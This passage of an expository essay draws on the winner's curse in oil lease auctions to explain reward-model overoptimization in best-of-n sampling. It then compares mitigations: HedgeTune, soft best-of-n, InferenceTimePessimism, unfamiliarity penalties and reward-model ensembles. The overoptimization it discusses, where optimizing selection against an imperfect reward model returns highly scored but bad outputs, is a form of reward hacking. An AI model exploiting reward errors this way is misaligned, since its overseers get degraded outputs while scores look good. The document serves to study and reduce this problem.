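This comparison can mislead for offshore leases because companies know things about the tracts that never enter the records, and promising tracts attract both more bidders and higher bids. Suppose tracts worth $60 million draw seven bidders and tracts worth $40 million draw four. Even if every company shades its bids correctly, the inferred values will be higher where there are more bidders, and the companies will seem to make no allowance for selection.

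Compiani, Haile and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Common Values, Unobserved Heterogeneity, and Endogenous Entry in U.S. Offshore Oil Lease*, addressed this problem using data from federal lease sales from 1954 to 1983. They needed a variable that affects the number of bidders but not the tract's value, and chose the number of different companies holding the active leases next to the tract. A neighbour can learn about a tract more cheaply than an outsider, so a tract whose surrounding leases belong to four companies should draw more bids than one whose surrounding leases all belong to one. The comparison holds fixed the number of neighbouring leases and which companies bid for them.

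They rejected private values in favour of common values once they allowed for hidden differences between tracts and the effect of those differences on the number of bidders. Without this adjustment, the evidence for common values disappeared. They did not use data on what the tracts produced, so their evidence is separate from the production records that Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter relied on. Both suggest that companies bid as if winning were bad news about the tract.

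The result depends on the assumptions that ownership of neighbouring leases affects bids only through the number of bidders, and that a tract's hidden quality scales all companies' valuations by the same factor. Compiani and colleagues also assumed that bidders know how many rivals they face, though they acknowledged some doubt about this. Companies usually knew who was taking part in late seismic surveys, but those that surveyed a tract bid on it only about 80% of the time.

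The same kind of test gives a different result for some other goods. Athey and Haile report that when Haile, Hong and Shum applied it to US timber auctions, their preliminary results suggested that common values may not matter for some types of contract. Timber buyers can walk through the forest and count the trees, so they may learn little from a rival's estimate.

Other economists have estimated complete models of bidding under uncertainty. Bajari and Hortaçsu (2003) studied coin auctions on eBay. They treated these as sealed-bid auctions in which the winner pays the second-highest bid, because many buyers wait until the last minutes to bid. Under that rule, a lower bid does not reduce the price a winner pays, so any shading must be an allowance for selection. They found that buyers bid less when they expected more rivals. Hong and Shum (2002) studied highway and other public contracts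 in New Jersey, where the lowest bid wins and a cautious firm asks for more than its estimated cost. In their model, costs were partly common and partly private. They concluded that, for many of the contracts, the state would typically pay more if more firms competed. This is a stronger effect than in the lease example, where extra bidders still help the seller. Both teams had to assume equilibrium bidding and particular shapes for the distribution of estimates, so their results measure how much bidders shade if they shade correctly. They also could not check the bidders' estimates against a later outcome, which was possible in the lease studies.

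### What a user of a reward model knows

To decide how much to shade a bid, a bidder needs to know how large estimation errors are, how many rivals there are, and what such objects tend to be worth. An oil company can learn the size of its errors from its own past estimates, as *The Winner's Curse and Linkage* points out. The number of rivals is harder to learn. According to *A Model for the Distribution of the Number of Bids*, some federal offshore leases draw more than a dozen bids and many draw none.

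A rival's estimate of a lease is information about that lease, so a bidder's allowance for the winner's curse has to grow with the number of rivals. In best-of-*n* sampling, the engineer chooses the number of candidates and so knows it exactly, but gains little from knowing it. Once the engineer knows what responses to the prompt are generally like and how large the errors are, one response's score adds no information about another's quality. Smith and Winkler's adjusted estimate for a response with a given score is therefore the same whether it beat three others or 999.

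The remaining inputs to the discount are the error size and the prior, and an ordinary reward model provides neither. An engineer can measure the average error where answers can be checked, but a discount can change the ranking of responses only if it varies between them.

An engineer can't determine the prior on quality from scores alone, even with thousands of responses from the reference policy, because the spread of those scores mixes real differences in quality with scoring errors. If the scores have a variance of 2, quality might account for 1.8 of it or for 0.2. A response that scores three points above average is probably about 2.7 points better than average in the first case and about 0.3 points better in the second.

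## Discounting rewards in best-of-n sampling

Subtracting the same amount from every score doesn't change which response wins, so an engineer who distrusts a reward model has to be cautious in some other way. The simplest way is to draw fewer responses. In the invented example where 1% of responses are bad but score highly, true quality peaks at 13 draws. With a real reward model, the engineer has to estimate the best number from data.

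### Finding the best number of draws

HedgeTune, a procedure from Khalaf and colleagues, needs a sample of responses with both a proxy score and a true score. The true scores could come from an answer key, human raters, or a larger reward model that is too slow to run on every response.

1. Replace each proxy score with its percentile *u*, the share of responses with lower scores.
2. Multiply each true score by *n* × *u* to the power *n* − 1, which is how much likelier best-of-*n* sampling is to return that response than a single draw. The average of these products estimates the winner's true reward.
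3. Find the *n* at which this average stops rising. At that point, the sum of true score × (1 + *n* log *u*) × *u* to the power *n* − 1 is zero.

The factor 1 + *n* log *u* is positive for percentiles above e to the power −1/*n* and negative below it. With *n* = 13, the dividing line is about the 93rd percentile. Drawing more responses shifts probability from the lower group to the upper group, which stops helping when the upper group is no better on average than the lower one.

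When *n* is large, nearly all the weight falls on a few responses with very high scores. By the usual formula for effective sample size, 1,000 labels on randomly drawn responses are about as informative as labels on 148 actual winners when *n* is 13, but only 4 when *n* is 512. An engineer who wants to draw hundreds of responses should therefore label mostly high-scoring ones and reweight them to correct for the uneven sampling.

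HedgeTune relies on Khalaf and colleagues' theorem that true reward has at most one turning point, so it can return the wrong *n* if the curve has more than one. The theorem's two stated conditions are that true reward is bounded and that a larger *n* favours higher scores over lower ones everywhere on the scale. These are easy to meet but don't rule out extra turning points. Even with one turning point, true reward may fall and then rise. HedgeTune's equation also holds at the bottom of such a curve, so plotting the curve is worthwhile before trusting the answer.

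The tests of HedgeTune used a gold model, proxies of only 44 million parameters, and 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. The proxies were trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong. Where true reward rose and then fell as *n* increased, HedgeTune found the peak. But it gives one *n* for all prompts, and the best *n* may differ between easy and hard prompts.

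### Choosing less sharply

Soft best-of-*n* sampling draws *n* responses and picks one at random, with probability proportional to e^(score/β). With two responses whose scores differ by one point and β = 1, it picks the higher-scoring one 73% of the time. As β approaches zero, the method approaches ordinary best-of-*n* sampling, and as β grows, it approaches a uniform random choice.

Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, derive the rule by maximizing the expected score plus β times the entropy of the choice, which measures how evenly the choice spreads over the candidates. As *n* grows, soft best-of-*n* approaches the ideal result of training with a KL penalty of the same β. If scores lie between 0 and 1, their bound implies that the KL divergence of soft best-of-*n* is at most 1/β for any *n*. The KL divergence of ordinary best-of-*n* sampling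 has no such limit when every response is improbable.

Soft best-of-*n* is sensitive to the scale of the scores. In the example with 1% bad responses, soft best-of-*n* with unlimited draws and the best possible β gives an average true quality of 0.4, while stopping at 13 draws gives 1.2. The average is low because the bad responses score far above most of the others, and the exponential gives them very large weights. Replacing the scores with percentiles removes this advantage and raises the average to 1.2. Khalaf and colleagues and Aminian and colleagues both use percentiles in their theory, but an engineer who applies the formula to raw scores may get much worse results.

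HedgeTune can also choose β. It finds the value at which percentile and true reward are uncorrelated among the responses that soft best-of-*n* selects. Khalaf and colleagues tried this on 60,000 responses to one prompt, with scores that were accurate except in the top 5%, where a higher score meant a lower true reward. With about 50 or more draws, soft best-of-*n* with the best β produced about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-*n*. With their trained proxies, it maintained the peak true reward at numbers of draws where the true reward from ordinary best-of-*n* had declined.

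Softening is a poor choice when scores are noisy but higher scores still mean better responses, because it passes over the best candidate for no benefit. Consistent with this, Aminian and colleagues found that softening helped most when the reward model was bad.

Khalaf and colleagues also proposed best-of-Poisson sampling, which draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, generates that many responses and returns the one with the highest score. The chance of returning a response at percentile *u* is then proportional to (μ*u* + 1)e^(μ*u*), which is close to a pure exponential. For the same average percentile, best-of-Poisson's KL divergence is at most 0.007 above the lowest possible.

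An engineer can therefore use Best-of-Poisson to preview how a policy might behave under different KL penalties without training it for each one, at least if the training uses percentiles as rewards. Best-of-Poisson does not protect against overoptimization by itself, since true reward peaks and then falls as μ grows, as it does when *n* grows.

### Limiting how much a high score can count

A reward model can be very accurate on average and still ruin best-of-*n* sampling. Suppose one response in 10,000 is worth 0 but scores 1, the highest possible score, and all other scores are accurate and lower. The mean squared error is 0.0001. Yet with 10,000 draws, best-of-*n* sampling returns the worthless response 63% of the time.

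*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) introduces InferenceTimePessimism, a method designed to prevent this. In reinforcement learning, pessimism means relying on a cautious estimate that is lower where the evidence is weaker. The method has two inputs, the number of draws and a caution parameter β, and works as follows.

1. Draw *n* responses and score them.
2. Find a cutoff *c* such that the average of max(0, score − *c*) ÷ β over all the responses is exactly 1. This quantity is each response's weight.
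3. Go through the responses in order and accept each with a probability proportional to its weight. Return the first one accepted.

Suppose four responses score 2, 4, 6 and 8. With β = 1, the cutoff is 5 and the weights are 0, 0, 1 and 3, so the method is three times as likely to choose the top response as the runner-up. With β = 3, the cutoff falls to 2, and the responses scoring 4, 6 and 8 have chances in the ratio 1 : 2 : 3. With β = 0.25, only the top response has any weight.

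Above the cutoff, a response's weight grows linearly with its score, whereas in soft best-of-*n* it grows exponentially. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and the cutoff is not negative, no response becomes more than 1/β times as likely as under the reference policy. Setting β to 0.01 therefore limits the chance of selecting the one-in-10,000 response in the example to about 1%, however many responses the engineer draws.

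The weights are the exact solution to a problem like the one that policy training solves, with the KL divergence replaced by the chi-squared divergence. That divergence averages the squared changes in responses' relative probabilities, so it penalizes large increases much more heavily. Huang and colleagues compare the resulting policy with any better policy that an engineer might hope to match. Ignoring constant factors, the average true reward falls short of that policy's by at most

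√*C* × ε + β × *C* + ε² ÷ β.

Here ε² is the mean squared error of the scores on the reference policy's responses, and *C* measures how rare the better policy's responses are under the reference policy. For example, *C* is 20 if the reference policy is correct 5% of the time and the better policy gives only those correct answers, in the same proportions. The method stays too close to the reference policy if β is too large and relies too much on the scores if β is too small. The best value is ε/√*C*, which makes all three terms equal to √*C* × ε.

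No method that only draws and scores responses can guarantee a much smaller shortfall than InferenceTimePessimism. With best-of-*n* sampling, the shortfall can be as large as ε to the power ⅔ (up to logarithmic factors), even with the best *n*. Reducing ε eightfold would therefore shrink the upper bound on the shortfall eightfold with InferenceTimePessimism, but perhaps only fourfold with best-of-*n*. The result is hard to apply because an engineer usually knows neither ε nor *C*, and so has to choose β by trial.

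Huang and colleagues tested the method with 8,192 draws per question. The table shows how much the method changed the accuracy of the language model Mistral-7B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, relative to the accuracy of a single draw. The standard errors are about two percentage points.

| Reward model | InferenceTimePessimism | Best-of-*n* |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant (1.4 billion parameters) | +4.2% | −12.1% |
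| Gemma-based (2 billion) | +25.4% | +22.5% |
| Llama-based (3 billion) | +57.3% | +58.3% |
| ArmoRM (8 billion) | +53.2% | +63.7% |

InferenceTimePessimism turned a loss into a small gain with the weakest reward model, made little difference with the middle two, and did ten percentage points worse than best-of-*n* sampling with ArmoRM. On one question that Huang and colleagues examined closely, ArmoRM's highest score for a wrong answer was below its highest score for a right one. With enough draws, best-of-*n* sampling would always get such a question right, and discounting rewards could only lower accuracy. The comparison also favours InferenceTimePessimism because it used the best β while *n* was fixed at 8,192. Huang and colleagues found that best-of-*n* with a well-chosen *n* did about as well.

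InferenceTimePessimism weights each response only by its score, so despite its name, it doesn't discount unreliable scores more than reliable ones. Two responses that both score 8 are equally likely to be selected, even if the reward model was trained on thousands of responses like the first and none like the second.

### Penalizing unfamiliar responses

Yu and colleagues' method, called caution, does make this distinction. It assumes that a reward model is less reliable on responses unlike those it usually scores, and it uses the model's internal activations to estimate how unusual a response is.

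The language model first answers questions from the GSM8K training set. A small second network is then trained to predict the reward model's tenth-layer activations from each question and answer. It learns to predict them well for typical answers but less well for unusual ones, so its squared error measures how unfamiliar an answer is. This training does not require knowing which answers are correct.

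To select a response, Yu and colleagues rescaled the scores and the prediction errors to have the same mean and variance, subtracted a multiple of the error from the score, and returned the one with the highest result. Unlike the softer selection rules, this penalty can change the ranking of the candidates. The table shows peak accuracy and, after the arrow, accuracy at 512 draws.

| Test set | Score only | Penalty only | Score and penalty |
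|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 81.3% → 80.3% | 82.6% → 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 12.3% → 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 22.9% → 22.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the penalty prevented most of the decline and raised the peak by about three percentage points. Yu and colleagues describe accuracy as rising steadily with more draws, though it ended 1.5 points below its peak. MATH-500 contains harder mathematics problems and BigBench-Hard mostly other kinds of reasoning, and the second network had not been trained on either. On both, choosing the most typical answer alone worked better than combining typicality with the reward model's score. A penalty can't make up for misleading reward scores, but an engineer can compare the two columns to see when to stop using the reward model.

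Some of the gain may come from filtering out badly formatted responses, which a few lines of code could also do, rather than from better judgement of mathematics. The prompt told the model to put its final answer after a particular marker. In one published example, the response that the reward model scored highest was long and wrong and left the marker out, while the one selected with the caution penalty was short and correct and included it. Yu and colleagues note that on easier problems most responses contain the right answer but not all follow the format, and that the penalty filters out those that don't.

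Accuracy depended on what the second network had to predict. When it predicted the output of a randomly initialized network, accuracy at 512 draws never exceeded 74.9%. A more elaborate second network predicted the activations much better but selected slightly worse answers. Yu and colleagues think it had also learned to predict unusual responses well, which would make its errors less informative.

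They also proved that, in a simplified model, caution selects better responses than best-of-*n* sampling. That model assumes normally distributed quality and independent, normally distributed errors, so even plain best-of-*n* keeps improving with more draws. The evidence that the penalty prevents a decline therefore comes from experiments, not the proof.

Unfamiliarity is also an imperfect sign of error. Discounting unfamiliar answers penalizes an unusually elegant proof and misses a common mistake. If most of the language model's answers are long, for example, long answers will be familiar, and a reward model that overrates them will go uncorrected. Disagreement among several reward models is a more direct sign of unreliable scores, but it takes more compute to measure.

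### When plain best-of-n is hard to beat

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) argues that earlier theory underrates best-of-*n* sampling. Huang and colleagues measured success by average true reward, but preference data only record which of two responses is better. Sriraman and Block instead use the win rate, the probability that the selected response beats a single draw from the reference policy.

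A terrible response can greatly lower the average reward, but in the win rate it counts as one loss, the same as a slightly inferior response. The examples that make best-of-*n* look inefficient rely on rare responses with very large differences in reward, so they lower the win rate only slightly.

Let ε now be the share of pairs of responses that the reward model ranks wrongly. Sriraman and Block proved that the win rate of best-of-*n* sampling falls short of a better policy's by no more than about

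*n* × ε × log(1/ε) + shortfall from too few draws.

The first term grows with *n* because more draws give misranked responses more chances to win. The second shrinks with *n* and depends on how much of the better policy's probability lies on responses that the reference policy rarely produces. They also proved that, if the engineer chooses *n* well, no other method that draws and scores responses can guarantee a much better result.

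For typical reward models the guarantee is very weak. If ε is 2%, as in the example with 1% bad responses, the first term reaches 1 at about 13 draws. A win rate can't fall short by more than 1, so the bound is uninformative beyond that point. If ε is 20%, it is uninformative even with four draws. The theorem supports the claim that other methods have no general advantage more strongly than the claim that best-of-*n* sampling is safe.

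On tasks where every answer is either right or wrong, the average reward is the share of right answers. Huang and colleagues proved that on these tasks, plain best-of-*n* with the right number of draws comes close to the best possible guarantee. They suggest this is why their own method rarely beat it by a clear margin.

Best-of-*n* still gets worse if *n* is too large, so Sriraman and Block also propose a variation. It draws many responses, keeps the top 1/*M* by score, and returns one at random. With *M* = 16 and 1,600 draws, it picks from the 100 highest-scoring responses. Extra draws only make the cutoff more precise, so Sriraman and Block's guarantee never worsens as the number of draws grows. They construct cases in which InferenceTimePessimism has a far worse win rate than this variation.

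The next table shows each method's results at its best setting in the example with 1% bad responses. The soft rules, InferenceTimePessimism and the top-1/*M* rule have unlimited draws.

| Method | Best setting | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-*n* | 13 draws | 1.2 |
| Best-of-Poisson | 13 draws on average | 1.2 |
| Soft best-of-*n*, raw scores | β = 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Soft best-of-*n*, percentiles | β = 0.07 | 1.2 |
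| InferenceTimePessimism, raw scores | β = 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Random choice from the top 1/*M* | *M* = 11 | 1.4 |
| Best-of-*n* with the bad responses ranked last | 64 draws | 2.3 |

The top-1/*M* rule beats 13 draws because a small batch sometimes contains nothing good, whereas every response in the top eleventh scores well. The order of the methods would change with a different kind of error. More generally, every rule except the one in the last row has to accept some bad responses to get the good ones, because it can't separate wrong high scores from accurate ones.

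### Choosing a method

An engineer with some true labels should first check whether more draws lower accuracy. Labelling 400 winners at 16 draws and another 400 at 512 gives a standard error of about three percentage points for the difference in accuracy, which is small enough to detect a fall like the one on GSM8K. If accuracy doesn't fall, plain best-of-*n* is the sensible choice. If it does, the engineer can use the labels to choose *n* with HedgeTune, or to choose *M* when there is enough compute for many draws. It is best to keep some labels aside to check the chosen setting, because that choice is also subject to the optimizer's curse.

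Without labels, it is hard to decide how heavily to penalize uncertainty, even with an estimate of it. On GSM8K, Yu and colleagues got the best results when the penalty had 60% to 80% of the total weight, but they needed an answer key to find that range. A rough guess would still have helped, since a 40% weight gave 76.0% accuracy at 512 draws, recovering more than half of the accuracy lost with the reward model alone. If the uncertainty estimate gives the likely size of each score's error, Smith and Winkler's formula sets the discount directly, though it also needs a prior. In either case it is safer to keep *n* moderate, since the penalty will miss errors in responses that look familiar.

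With neither labels nor an uncertainty estimate, the best option is plain best-of-*n* with perhaps 4 to 16 draws. Gui and colleagues found few failures with up to 32. The softer rules are no safer here, because setting β and *M* also requires true labels. An engineer who can read the reward model's internal activations can still estimate uncertainty without labels, because the network that measures unfamiliarity trains only on prompts and the language model's own responses.

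## Pooling information among bidders

Bidders who share what they know can make their estimates more accurate, and then they need a smaller discount. A discount alone compensates for the noise in an estimate without reducing it.

Suppose *k* companies estimate the value of the same lease. Each estimate has an error variance of *s*, and any two errors have a correlation of *r*. The average of the estimates then has an error variance of

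*s* × (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*).

The formula follows from the variance of the sum of the *k* errors, which is *s* for each error plus *r* × *s* for each of the *k*(*k* − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing by *k*² gives the variance of the average. With independent errors, averaging five estimates cuts the variance to a fifth. With a correlation of 0.5, it cuts the variance only to 0.6*s*, and adding more estimates can't bring it below 0.5*s*. If each company's error has a standard deviation of $10 million, as in the lease example, the standard deviation for the average of five is $4.5 million with independent errors and $7.7 million with a correlation of 0.5. The same limit applies when an engineer averages the scores of several reward models.

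### One survey, six interpretations

Oil companies routinely shared the cost of seismic data. Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter describe the usual arrangement, in which a geophysical company surveyed about 50 tracts for roughly $12 million and six oil companies paid $2 million each for the results. The buyers often didn't know who the others were. Each company's geologists then interpreted the data and rejected at least half of the tracts, but different companies kept different ones. The companies bought more data on the tracts they liked, and some also surveyed tracts they had already rejected so that rivals could not tell which ones interested them.

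Each company got a better survey than it could have bought alone for $2 million, but any fault in the data misled all six. If the data and the interpretation contribute equally to the error variance, the correlation between companies' errors is 0.5. Averaging all six interpretations would then remove about 42% of the variance, and most of the remaining variance would come from the shared data. The companies did not normally pool their interpretations, because each would have lost its advantage over the others by sharing.

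### Joint bids

Companies could go further and bid together, which was legal for all of them until late 1975. They usually signed an agreement covering 25 to 50 tracts after they had seen the seismic data. Hendricks, Porter and Tan (2003), in *Bidding Rings and the Winner's Curse*, quote Mobil's account of how the partners then set their bids. Each partner named the most it was willing to bid on a tract, and the highest figure became the group's bid. Partners who thought it too high could drop out or sometimes take a smaller share.

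If four partners adopted the highest of their estimates of the $20 million lease instead of averaging them, they would start from $30.3 million before facing any outside rival. In practice, the partner with the highest estimate could see whether the others were willing to pay their share, and a refusal was a useful warning.

A joint bid also takes competitors out of the auction. The next table separates this effect from the gain in accuracy. It assumes that sixteen companies' estimates have independent errors and that all the companies shade their bids correctly for the $20 million lease.

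| Arrangement | Average highest estimate | Average price | Winner's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen separate bidders | $37.7 million | $18.3 million | $1.7 million |
| Four groups, each using one member's estimate | $30.3 million | $15.2 million | $4.8 million |
| Four groups, each averaging four estimates | $25.1 million | $17.6 million | $2.4 million |

Merging the companies without sharing their estimates costs the government $3.1 million. If they share the estimates, the government recovers $2.4 million, because better-informed groups compete more closely. The result is worse for the government when there are fewer companies to begin with. If eight companies form two groups of four and share their estimates, the price falls from $17.4 million to $14.0 million.

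Many joint bids pooled money rather than information. In *Joint Bidding in Federal OCS Auctions*, Hendricks and Porter (1992) studied 2,510 tracts sold between 1954 and 1979. In the 1970s, large companies bid with small partners about as often as they bid alone. These partnerships formed to bid on the most expensive tracts, and Hendricks and Porter believe that most of the small partners did no exploration of their own. The large company supplied the expertise and its partners the capital. When only one partner has an estimate, bidding jointly does not reduce its error.

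Joint bids between large companies are more informative, since each partner usually had its own estimate. From 1970 to 1973 these bids averaged $5.3 million, slightly less than the $5.5 million average for large companies bidding alone. Companies short of capital would have sought partners mainly for expensive tracts, so Hendricks and Porter suspected that some large companies bid together to weaken competition. Tracts won jointly were also worth more on average than tracts won alone, so the partners' profits could have come from choosing better tracts or from paying less for them.

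### The 1975 ban

In late 1975 the US Department of the Interior barred the world's eight largest crude oil producers from bidding jointly, and Congress passed a similar ban that December. Producers above the threshold of 1.6 million barrels a day could still submit joint bids with smaller companies.

*The Ban on Intramajor Joint Bids in Federal Petroleum Offshore Lease Sales* (Mulholland, 1984), a staff report for the Federal Trade Commission, found that government revenue stayed about the same or fell slightly after the ban, allowing for the quality of the tracts. Revenue should have risen if joint bids had mainly suppressed competition. Smaller companies submitted more bids per tract after the ban, but large companies submitted fewer. Mulholland also found no pattern of large companies getting bargains before the ban, whether they bid alone or together.

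This is consistent with the sixteen-company example, in which the loss of competition and the gain in accuracy nearly cancel. It is also consistent with joint bids never having mattered much. Oil prices and leasing policy were changing at the same time, so a small effect would be hard to detect.

Joint bids among large companies averaged $10.1 million in 1974–79, twice as much as their solo bids. This was the one hint Hendricks and Porter saw that the ban had mattered, but most of those joint bids came before 1976, so the ban can hardly explain them.

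Large companies bid jointly with one another most in unexplored areas. In a December 1973 sale off Mississippi, Alabama and Florida, Mulholland found that 78% of their payments came from such bids. In three sales off Louisiana and Texas the next year, the figure was between 35% and 44%. Sharing risk and information is more valuable in a new area, though Mulholland notes that fewer smaller companies were also available as partners.

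### Why a company with good news may refuse to share

Despite these advantages, joint bids made up only 18.6% of the bids by the twelve most active companies and consortia between 1954 and 1970. Hendricks, Porter and Tan argue that the winner's curse itself can hinder cooperation.

A simplified version of their model shows how. A lease is worth $5 million plus two amounts, each equally likely to be anything from zero to $10 million. One company knows the first amount and another knows the second. Drilling and the government's minimum price together cost $15 million, so the lease is worth buying only if the two amounts add up to more than $10 million.

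Suppose the companies bid separately and one knows its amount is $6 million. If it wins, the other amount is probably lower and averages $3 million. The lease would then be worth only $14 million on average, so the company stays out. Neither company bids unless its amount is at least $6.67 million. If both amounts are $6 million, the lease is worth $17 million and nobody buys it. Partners who shared their information would have bought it and made $2 million.

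Before they learn their amounts, both companies should want to share. Splitting costs and revenue equally gives each an expected profit of $0.83 million, compared with $0.43 million from bidding separately. But the companies negotiate after they have studied the tract, and one that knows its amount is $10 million expects $2.50 million from sharing and $2.78 million from bidding alone. Its rival stays out two times in three for fear of the winner's curse, so the company can win without bidding very high, whereas sharing would give half the profit to a partner who often has bad news about the tract.

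Partners can reduce the problem by holding a private auction for the right to represent the group, with the winner paying the others. Hendricks, Porter and Tan proved that such an auction always works with private values. With common values, it can fail when there are few bidders, expectations are low and drilling costs are substantial.

They therefore expected, and found, fewer joint bids on marginal tracts. They left out Shell and Forest, which almost never bid with other large companies. On tracts where two of the remaining ten companies were potential bidders, 7% of those companies' bids were joint. The share was 17% to 18% with three or four potential bidders and 22% to 27% with five or more.

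Part of that rise may be mechanical, because two companies can form only one pair and ten can form 45. A comparison among tracts with two to four potential bidders is more convincing. Where Shell was also interested, which suggests a promising tract, 29.5% of the ten companies' bids were joint, compared with 9.5% where Shell was not.

Fear that the government would reject a joint bid is an unlikely explanation, since it rejected 1.8% of the highest joint bids and 7.9% of the highest solo bids. There is also little sign of hidden cooperation. Pairs of companies that bid jointly in one area competed in other areas of the same sale about as often as pairs that did not bid jointly.

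The winner's curse may have discouraged some joint bids, but it probably does not explain by itself why they were so uncommon. In the simplified example, only a company whose amount is above $9.4 million would refuse to share, which happens about 6% of the time. Real agreements also covered dozens of tracts, so a company with excellent news about one tract could still gain from cooperating on the rest.

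Shell may have bid alone for the simpler reason that a well-informed company can lose accuracy by averaging its estimate with a partner's. Shell had a reputation for better seismic technology and geologists. Suppose the errors in two companies' estimates are independent, with standard deviations of $10 million and $20 million. The error in the plain average then has a standard deviation of $11.2 million. Giving the better estimate four times as much weight lowers this to $8.9 million, but the partners must first agree on whose estimate is better.

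### Bidding against a better-informed neighbour

On drainage tracts, everyone knew which bidders were better informed, because the owners of adjacent leases had already drilled. In *An Empirical Study of an Auction with Asymmetric Information*, Hendricks and Porter (1988) examined 114 such leases sold between 1959 and 1969. Bidding by these neighbours, together with public information about the tracts, explained 64% of the variation in the tracts' eventual profitability. Bidding by outsiders, together with the same public information, explained only 15%.

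Adding the outsiders' bids to the neighbours' raised the figure to 70%. Hendricks and Porter judged this increase statistically insignificant, but they seem to have swapped the degrees of freedom when they looked up the critical value. Their test statistic of 3.22 is below the 3.71 they used but above the correct threshold of about 2.2. Outsiders therefore probably had some useful information of their own, though much less than the neighbours.

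The follow-up, Hendricks and Porter's *Bidding behaviour in OCS drainage auctions* (1993), gives net returns in 1972 dollars for leases sold between 1959 and 1973.

| Winner | Leases | Average net return ($ million) | Standard error ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour | 75 | 5.03 | 2.41 |
| Outsider, when a neighbour also bid | 37 | 1.91 | 3.24 |
| Outsider, when no neighbour bid | 12 | −1.85 | 0.93 |
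| All outsiders | 49 | 0.99 | 2.46 |

Outsiders earned about nothing on average, allowing for the large standard errors. They lost money when no neighbour bid, because neighbours usually had a good reason not to bid. The difference in average earnings between neighbours and outsiders is only a little more than one standard error, so the evidence that neighbours knew more comes mainly from their bids.

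Outsiders have a reason to bid. If they always stayed away, a neighbour could buy every good tract at the minimum price, and an outsider could profit by bidding slightly more. In equilibrium, outsiders bid often enough to keep the neighbour's bids up, and unpredictably enough that the neighbour cannot outbid them on every good tract. Outsiders then break even on average.

Neighbours also appear to have cooperated. Of the 74 tracts with more than one neighbour, fewer than a quarter drew bids from more than one of them. Competition between well-informed neighbours should have eliminated most of their profit, but Hendricks and Porter found that net returns were not significantly lower on these tracts. The neighbours may already have agreed to manage a shared deposit, which would have made it easy to divide the gains.

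### Public information and open auctions

A seller can weaken a bidder's private advantage by publishing information. In theory, this also raises the average price when the object is worth the same to every bidder. The laboratory auction, in which each signal lies within $30 of the object's value, shows why.

Suppose the object is worth $150 and seven bidders have signals evenly spread from $127.50 to $172.50. A rational bidder with a signal of $150 works out a bid by assuming that this signal is the highest, in which case the object should be worth about $127.50 and the lowest signal should be about $105. If the seller then announces that the lowest signal is $127.50, it is higher than this bidder expected, so the bidder's estimate rises to $138.75. The bidder with the highest signal already expected the lowest to be about $127.50 and still values the object at $150, but has to bid more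 because the others will.

A bidder who ignores selection reacts in the opposite way. With the highest signal, this bidder thinks the object is worth $172.50. The announcement rules out any value above $157.50, because the lowest signal is at most $30 too low. The bidder therefore bids less, and the seller can lose money by making a truthful announcement.

Kagel and Levin tested this in 1986 by announcing the lowest signal to bidders who had already taken part in at least one such experiment. In groups of three or four, revenue rose by 38% of the predicted amount. In groups of six or seven, where many winners still bid too high, revenue fell by $1.79 per auction instead of rising by the predicted $1.78. Kagel later noted a mistake in the 1986 prediction, but the corrected prediction is an even larger rise.

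An ascending auction can release similar information without an announcement. In the version that Levin, Kagel and Richard tested in 1996, the price rose steadily, everyone could see when a bidder dropped out, and bidders who dropped out could not return. If bidders are rational, the one with the lowest signal drops out first, when the price reaches that signal, so the others learn what it was. The table compares average revenue in ascending and sealed-bid auctions, using results that Kagel reports. In the table, ε is the largest possible error in a signal.

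| Bidders | Experience | ε | Predicted change in revenue | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | None | $6 | +$1.54 | −$1.54 |
| 4 | None | $12 | +$2.76 | −$0.54 |
| 7 | None | $12 | +$1.08 | −$1.95 |
| 4 | Extensive | $18 | +$3.96 | +$2.21 |
| 7 | Extensive | $18 | +$2.85 | −$0.25 |

Sellers clearly gained from ascending auctions only when four experienced bidders took part. Inexperienced bidders still lost money in ascending auctions, but less than in sealed-bid ones, so sellers received less. These bidders also learned less from watching others drop out than from an announcement. In a later experiment with six inexperienced bidders, winners of ascending auctions lost $1.55 on average, but made $1.56 when the experimenters announced the lowest signal beforehand.

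Rational bidders in this design would average their own signal with the first dropout price and ignore later dropout prices. Levin, Kagel and Richard found that people instead used their own signal and the most recent dropout price, and gave their own signal less weight as more rivals left. This is roughly what they would do if they were averaging everyone's signals. This approach led to nearly the same prices as the rational rule, and bidders could follow it without understanding why winning is bad news.

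## Combining several reward models

Engineers can pool reward models much as bidding partners pool estimates. They score each response with an ensemble of several models and choose the one with the highest combined score. This helps less when the models overrate the same responses.

In the invented example where 1% of responses score 4 but have a true quality of −2, the winner of 64 draws has an average quality of 0.28. Suppose three reward models each overrate a different 1% of responses in this way and score everything else accurately. A response that one of them overrates gets scores of 4, −2 and −2. These average zero, so the response almost never wins, and the winner's average quality rises to about 2.3. If all three models overrate the same 1%, those responses still average a score of 4, and the winner's average quality stays at 0.28.

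### Four ways to combine reward models

Suppose three reward models score three responses to the same prompt.

| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Minimum | Mean − ¼ × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 9 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5.5 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The mean picks A, the minimum picks C, and the mean minus a quarter of the variance picks B. (The variance is the average squared distance of the three scores from their mean.)

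Taking the minimum score avoids overrating a response as long as at least one model does not overrate it, but one mistaken low score can rule out a good response. With the variance penalty, the engineer has to choose the multiplier. A wins if the multiplier is below 1/6, B if it is between 1/6 and 1/2, and C if it is higher. Doubling every score has the same effect as doubling the multiplier, so a multiplier that worked for one set of reward models may be wrong for another.

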